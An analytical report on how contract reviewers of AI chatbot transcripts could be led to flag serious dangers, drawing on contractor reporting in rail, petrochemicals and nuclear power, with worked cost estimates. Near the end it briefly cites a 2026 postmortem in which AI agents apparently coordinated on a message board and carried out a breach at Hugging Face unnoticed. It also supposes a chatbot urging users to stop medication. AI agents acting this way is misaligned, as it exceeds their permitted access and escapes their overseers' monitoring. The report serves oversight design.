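| Broader instruction | Noticing a matter and judging it reportable | More false alarms |
| Cross-role flagging | Reporting | A team at the client to receive the flags |
| Paid time for flags | Reporting | Wages |
| Feedback to the person who flagged | Reporting the next time | Investigators' time |
| Generalist review tier | Reaching a reviewer, and noticing | Reading time |
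| Direct employment | Reporting | Higher overheads, less flexibility |
| AI screening for unlisted concerns | Reaching a reviewer | Software reads every conversation |

No published trial seems to have tested these fixes on people who review AI transcripts. But companies and regulators in several dangerous industries have spent decades trying to get workers, including contractors, to report hazards.

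### Whether contractors report less than employees

On 23 October 1989, an explosion and fire at a Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and injured 232. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration then gave the John Gray Institute $1.3 million to study contract labour in the petrochemical industry. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991), the researchers surveyed 600 employees, 600 contract workers, plant managers and contracting firms.

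Contract workers received less safety training and were less likely to join safety discussions on site. In 1989, 15 percent of them had an injury that needed a doctor, compared with 9 percent of employees. Contractors did more dangerous jobs, which may explain some of that gap. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (1991) reports that the industry disputed the study. The published findings don't compare how often the two groups reported hazards.

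The study did expose a flaw in the records. Frazier (1991) told Congress in *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* that contractors' injuries went into their employers' records rather than the plant's. An injury at a refinery could therefore count as a construction injury, and the petrochemical industry's official injury rate was below the national average. More than 80 percent of the plants had safety committees, but contract workers rarely took part in them. Like the contractors' injury records, reviewers' concerns kept in a vendor's own files could make a client's product look safer than it is.

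Clients may have a legal reason to avoid instructing contract workers directly. A research review from the Upjohn Institute cites a finding that petrochemical plant managers left training mainly to contractors to avoid liability. An AI company's lawyers might similarly prefer that the company not instruct a vendor's staff itself.

The best comparison of reporting comes from Britain's railways, though it concerns injuries to workers rather than hazards they saw. Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, had to report both major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which keep someone from their normal duties for more than three days. A sprained back is easier to hide than a broken leg, so a low ratio of reported lost-time to major injuries suggests that people are hiding the milder ones. RSSB, the industry's safety body, calculated the ratios below in its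 *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), and considered three to one reasonable for this kind of work.

| Period | Maintenance (mostly employees) | Infrastructure projects (mostly contractors' staff) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Later in 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

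RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries went unreported in the two groups over five years, about 80 percent of them in infrastructure projects. So contractors' staff very probably reported a smaller share of their injuries than employees did.

Most contract work was on "zero-hours" terms, which guaranteed no future shifts, and workers feared not being called back if they reported an accident. Their companies also feared reporting accidents, because Network Rail compared contractors' accident rates when it awarded work. In 2006 it suspended one large contractor, Carillion, from bidding, and some people in the industry thought Carillion had been penalised partly for reporting honestly. A monitoring vendor might similarly worry that passing on many alarming flags would put its contract at risk.

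The last row of the table is more encouraging. In 2010, Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on what they had to report, and began checking the reports more closely. The contractors' ratio rose from 0.6 to 2.5 over about six months, although zero-hours work remained common. But the rail regulator had just complained about the missing injuries, and RSSB was investigating them, so the rise can't be credited to the briefing alone.

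Some incidents that workers reported to their employers did not reach the industry's shared system. In an earlier study, analysts searched that system for 3,316 incidents from eight contractors' own databases. They found only a third, and most of the missing ones should have been there.

### A route around the vendor

Cross-role flagging is meant to prevent that kind of loss. In 1996, a team from the University of Strathclyde built a confidential reporting scheme called CIRAS for Scotland's passenger trains. It was similar to CHIRP, which British aviation had used for more than a decade. CIRAS spread to the whole mainline network after the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people in 1999. Langer, Miles and Morris (2017) describe how CIRAS works in *Mitigating Safety Risk Through Confidential Reporting*.

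A worker can take a concern to CIRAS instead of a manager. CIRAS staff know who the worker is, so they can ask questions, but they don't reveal the worker's identity to the company. They send the concern to the company, press it for a response, and make sure the worker hears what the company did. The worker may report any company, including a client, according to RSSB's *Confidential Reporting (CIRAS)*. Member companies pay for the scheme through an annual levy.

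Langer and colleagues report that in 76 percent of cases the worker had already raised the matter internally and found the response unsatisfactory. More than 70 percent of reports led the company to act on the problem. Companies also said that 35 percent of reports gave them new information. If the 76 and 35 percent figures cover the same reports, at least 11 percent of reports gave the company new information about something a worker had already raised internally. Either the internal report had not got past a supervisor, or CIRAS had drawn out more detail.

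Langer and colleagues all work for CIRAS, and they concede that it is hard to say how many accidents it has prevented. They don't separate contractors from employees, so we can't tell from their figures whether CIRAS narrowed the reporting gap. The scheme already covered the mainline railway while hundreds of injuries went unreported, so it didn't close the gap by itself. But Network Rail only began requiring its subcontractors to join in 2015. Comparing their reporting before and after that year would be informative, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

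More recently, RSSB held interviews and focus groups with track workers and safety managers, including some from contractors and agencies. According to CIRAS's summary, *Research investigates the reporting gap*, 85 percent of participants had reported a safety concern at some point. People who agree to discuss reporting are probably more willing to report than most, and the summary again has no separate figure for contractors.

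Some managers see the need for such a scheme as a bad sign. In RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture*, Gareth Llewellyn, who was trying to change Network Rail's safety culture, called CIRAS a "sticking plaster" for companies whose culture is "rubbish". A company with a healthy culture may need it less, but an AI company can add a reporting channel in a few weeks, while changing the culture of a vendor on another continent could take years, if it is possible at all.

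The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines outside channels for raising concerns with regulations that prohibit retaliation against workers who raise them. Its *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* makes contractors and subcontractors, as well as plant operators, responsible for letting workers raise safety concerns without fear. But the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) describes the wider duty to maintain a good environment for speaking up as expected "although not required by regulation".

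Workers can also go directly to the Commission, which received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Complaints of discrimination against people who had raised concerns were among the most common, which suggests that legal protection hasn't persuaded everyone that speaking up is safe. By April 2025 the Commission hadn't substantiated any of the 2024 discrimination complaints, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

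For a Project Lily reviewer, cross-role flagging could be a button in the rating software that sends the transcript and a short note to OpenAI's safety team, without showing the vendor who pressed it. Putting the button in the software matters because managers can block other forms of publicity. When RSSB opened a confidential phone line for its review, some line managers deliberately kept the notice about it from their staff. Of the 36 people who gave information through the line, only five said they were with contractors, and all five were managers.

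The client would also have to promise vendors that it won't count flags against them when it renews contracts. And it would need people to read the flags. If the button sends flags to a project manager who only handles ratings, they will get past the vendor but go no further than that manager.

### Instructions, paid time and feedback

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the guide, such as "If a conversation suggests that someone may come to serious harm, flag it, even if this has nothing to do with your task." Reviewers would then know that they are allowed to care about the user as well as the reply. The sentence may also help them notice danger. Radiologists found a tumour far more often when it was named on a checklist, although this sentence is less specific.

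Evidence from the railways suggests that better instructions would only partly fix under-reporting. RSSB found that some managers had misunderstood the rules on injuries, which better briefing could fix. But it attributed most under-reporting to people who knew the rules and chose not to follow them, and warned that retraining them would not help. Similarly, Rail Technology Magazine's *Collecting safety culture data confidentially* reports that 88 percent of surveyed CIRAS users knew what they could report, but only 41 percent were confident of getting feedback if they reported something internally.

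An instruction may help transcript reviewers more than it helps track workers. The Siri graders and the reviewers of Google's recordings had no clear guidance on dangerous material, whereas railway workers have had such guidance for years.

Paying reviewers for the time they spend on flags removes one of the costs in the flagging condition, their lost earnings. The NRC suggests that nuclear employers let staff report concerns during working hours. If a reviewer has a quota, the software should also pause the timer during flagging, or the ten minutes will still count against the day's target. Some reviewers might file flags to get a paid break, but a supervisor could spot someone who flags ten times as often as everyone else. Paying a bonus for each flag would be worse, because it would reward reviewers for flagging anything remotely odd.

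A short form would save more money than any rule about breaks. The railway guidance that CIRAS describes recommends that track workers not have to code and classify their reports. A reviewer could likewise write two sentences and let the investigators decide whether the matter is fraud, abuse or something that fits no existing category.

Feedback may do more than money to encourage people to report again. Among CIRAS users who had first reported a problem internally, 57 percent thought the response was inadequate, 24 percent said the company had agreed on a remedy but not carried it out, and 15 percent got no response. These users were bound to be less satisfied than average because they had gone on to an outside body. But their answers show what discouraged them, and most had been willing to try their employer first.

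An AI company can't tell a contractor everything it learns about a user, but it could send one of a few stock replies: "We acted on this", "We looked and found no danger", or "We already knew". At one minute each, a thousand replies would take about 17 hours. Reviewers would also learn from the replies which kinds of passage turn out to be harmless, which might reduce false alarms later.

### The price of more flags

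Suppose, using invented rates, that reviewers read 100,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a serious matter outside their task. With narrow instructions, they report 30 percent of those 20 and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the rest. After the client broadens the instructions, adds a button for reporting such matters and pays for the time reporting takes, they report 80 percent of the 20 and wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest.

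| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious matters reported | 6 | 16 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Total flags | About 506 | About 2,016 |
| Share of flags that are serious | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Time to check them, at five minutes each | 42 hours | 168 hours |
| Time to write them, at two minutes each | 17 hours | 67 hours |

The ten additional matters took about 176 hours, or 17.6 hours each. At $50 an hour, that is roughly $880 per matter. That is well worth paying to learn of a planned killing but not of a stolen streaming password, so the instruction should define "serious" narrowly enough to exclude the password.

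Investigators might look less carefully if only one in every 126 flags is a real danger, since radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. But even if investigators recognised all six real dangers under the old rules, they would have to miss more than ten of the 16 under the new ones before the client ended up worse off. The client can also check them by adding a few invented cases with known answers.

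False alarms might be much rarer than in this example. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors. If reviewers' flags were right that often, 16 real concerns would come with only 57 false alarms, and checking all 73 would take about six hours. But people who write to a nuclear regulator have probably thought harder than a contractor who presses a button, so the true rate for reviewers could be anywhere between the rate in this example and the NRC's. A client could measure it within weeks by giving the button to a hundred reviewers.

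### A second group of readers

A generalist review tier could catch what the first readers miss, or what never reached them. If generalists read a random 2 percent of the same 100,000 transcripts, they would read 2,000. They would expect to come across only 0.4 of the 20 serious matters, and there is a 67 percent chance that they would see none of them:

P(none) = (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.67

They would have to read 80,000 transcripts at random to expect to come across 16 of the 20, as many as the reviewers reported after the fixes. At ten minutes each, this would take more than 13,000 hours, so random reading is a very poor way to find one man who is planning to hurt his former wife.

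Finding a widespread problem is a different matter. Suppose that a chatbot has begun encouraging users to stop taking their medication, and does so in one transcript in 500. The chance that at least one example turns up in the sample is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Reading the sample would take about 333 hours. But a single example can look like a fluke, and generalists will overlook some examples. If they recognise half of the examples they read, they have about a 59 percent chance of recognising at least two. They would do better with shared notes, because a reader who finds something slightly odd could see that a colleague found the same thing the week before.

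The share of ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07 percent, suggests how large a sample such a tier would need. A random sample of 2,000 users' chats would have had a 75 percent chance of including at least one of these people, but only a 17 percent chance of including three or more. A sample of 10,000 users would have included seven on average, which might have been enough for somebody to ask questions before the emails started reaching Sam Altman.

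Generalists could read more of the very long conversations, or more transcripts similar to those that reviewers flagged, and keep a smaller random sample to catch problems that nobody has thought of. They should find more dangers per hour this way, but they would have to correct for the uneven sampling to estimate how common a problem is.

### Employing reviewers directly

Barrett wants platforms to employ their moderators directly and double their number. In Axios' *A call to end outsourced content moderation for social media platforms*, he says the use of vendors amounts to "an outsourcing of responsibility" for users' safety. Direct employment should make reporting less risky for a reviewer who now depends on the next short contract.

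Some evidence suggests that outsourcing can harm people other than workers and their employers. The Upjohn Institute's review describes a study in which outsourced hospital cleaners felt isolated from other staff, and outsourcing led to more infections. Cleaners who have no contact with nurses may be less likely to mention a dirty ward, but worse cleaning could also explain the infections.

Network Rail's experience suggests that bringing work in-house may not be enough to sustain good reporting. It took track maintenance in-house in 2004. In the previous three years, when contractors did this work, the ratio of lost-time to major injuries among all Network Rail's staff and contractors was between 2.6 and 4.5, which gives no sign that lost-time injuries were widely hidden. The in-house maintenance workers reported well at first, but by 2009/10 their ratio had fallen to 1.5. In 2007, Network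 Rail had introduced league tables in which maintenance units lost points for accidents.

These employees told RSSB that they feared redundancy, bad shifts and the loss of overtime. Some noticed that senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?" If an AI company hires its reviewers as employees but ranks their teams by speed, they could become just as reluctant to report concerns.

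Direct employment also doesn't suit projects that need hundreds of raters for a few months. Longer guaranteed contracts would give some of the same security for less money, and RSSB suggested that Network Rail consider more guaranteed hours. The case for directly employing the people who receive the flags is much stronger, because there are fewer of them, they need access to users' accounts, and they have to be able to argue with the company's lawyers.

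### Software that looks for anything alarming

Existing classifiers mostly search for dangers that a company has listed. A client could instead ask a language model to read each transcript and describe anything a sensible person would want someone to know about. The model could read conversations that never reach a human reviewer, where better instructions or a better reporting button would not help.

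Checking every flag is practical for 100,000 transcripts but not for a billion. If the model finds 12 of the 20 serious matters in 100,000 transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, it produces about 112 flags, which take nine hours to check at five minutes each. But a company wouldn't buy such a system to read so few transcripts. At the same invented error rate, a billion conversations a week would produce a million false alarms, and more than 2,000 people would have to work full-time to check them. The company would have to rank the flags and read only the worst, so it would again have to decide in advance what counts as bad.

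After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it hadn't applied the safeguards it uses on released models to the internal tests. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the company thinks monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably have caught their behaviour sooner. That is plausible, but OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack and didn't grasp what it meant, so they might not have understood another alert either.

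IANS, a cybersecurity advisory firm, recommends two measures that address this weakness. Companies should define beforehand when an agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident and how to respond. They should also compare logs across many runs, because some behaviour looks suspicious only when the logs are read together. A person reading a single agent's log could see a harmless request for a missing file and have no way of knowing that hundreds of other agents were answering it.

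Software and human reviewers also make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep both. When a reviewer flags something the software passed as harmless, the client learns about a gap in its screening and gets an example it can use to improve it.

### Privacy, the police and the main task

Users have good reason to object to all this. Someone who lets a company use their chats to improve a product hasn't agreed to have strangers search those chats for signs of trouble. If people expect this, some will stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner, and may tell nobody else. The users flagged by mistake will often be novelists, people with dark humour, or people writing in a dialect the reviewer doesn't know well.

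The fixes intrude on users' privacy to different degrees. In the worked example, reviewers had already read all 100,000 transcripts, and better reporting sent about 1,500 more of them to a second reader. A generalist tier that reads 2,000 transcripts intrudes to a similar degree. AI screening has the widest reach because it covers every conversation, although most people would probably rather have software read their chats than a contractor.

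A company can also wait to identify a user until someone has judged the flag serious. The person who checks the flag should see the same text as the reviewer, without a name, and should pass only serious cases to someone who can open the account. If checkers passed on one flag in 20, investigators would open about 100 accounts, and the other users, about 1,900, would stay anonymous. At most 16 of the 100 accounts would involve a real danger, so some harm to privacy would remain. The company should at least tell users about the practice and promptly delete the flags it dismisses.

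A related worry is that untrained contractors will send the police to innocent people's homes. But a flag is a request for someone better trained to look, and the button should not be connected to the police. CIRAS keeps the same separation by sending concerns to the company and leaving regulators out of it. (Any legal right a reviewer has to contact the authorities directly is a separate matter.)

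Some risk remains because investigators make mistakes too. If they wrongly referred one in 200 harmless flags, the rise from 500 to 2,000 such flags would increase the number of innocent people reported from two or three to ten. Such mistakes are serious because a police visit can go badly wrong, especially for somebody in a mental health crisis. Requiring a second investigator to approve each referral would add little work, since there would be so few referrals.

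Clients may worry more that reviewers who are watching for threats will rate a chatbot's tone less consistently, and the experiments on narrow tasks give some support to this fear. One way to limit this problem is to ask reviewers, after they finish scoring each transcript, "Was there anything here that someone should look at?" If rating a transcript takes ten minutes and answering the question takes five seconds, the question would add about 139 hours over 100,000 transcripts, or less than 1 percent of the total. Reviewers who know the question is coming may also read a little more attentively.

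The client could test this by giving the question to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' quality scores. It could also add a few invented threats to both groups' queues, much as researchers added mammograms to a hospital's workload, and count how many each group flags.
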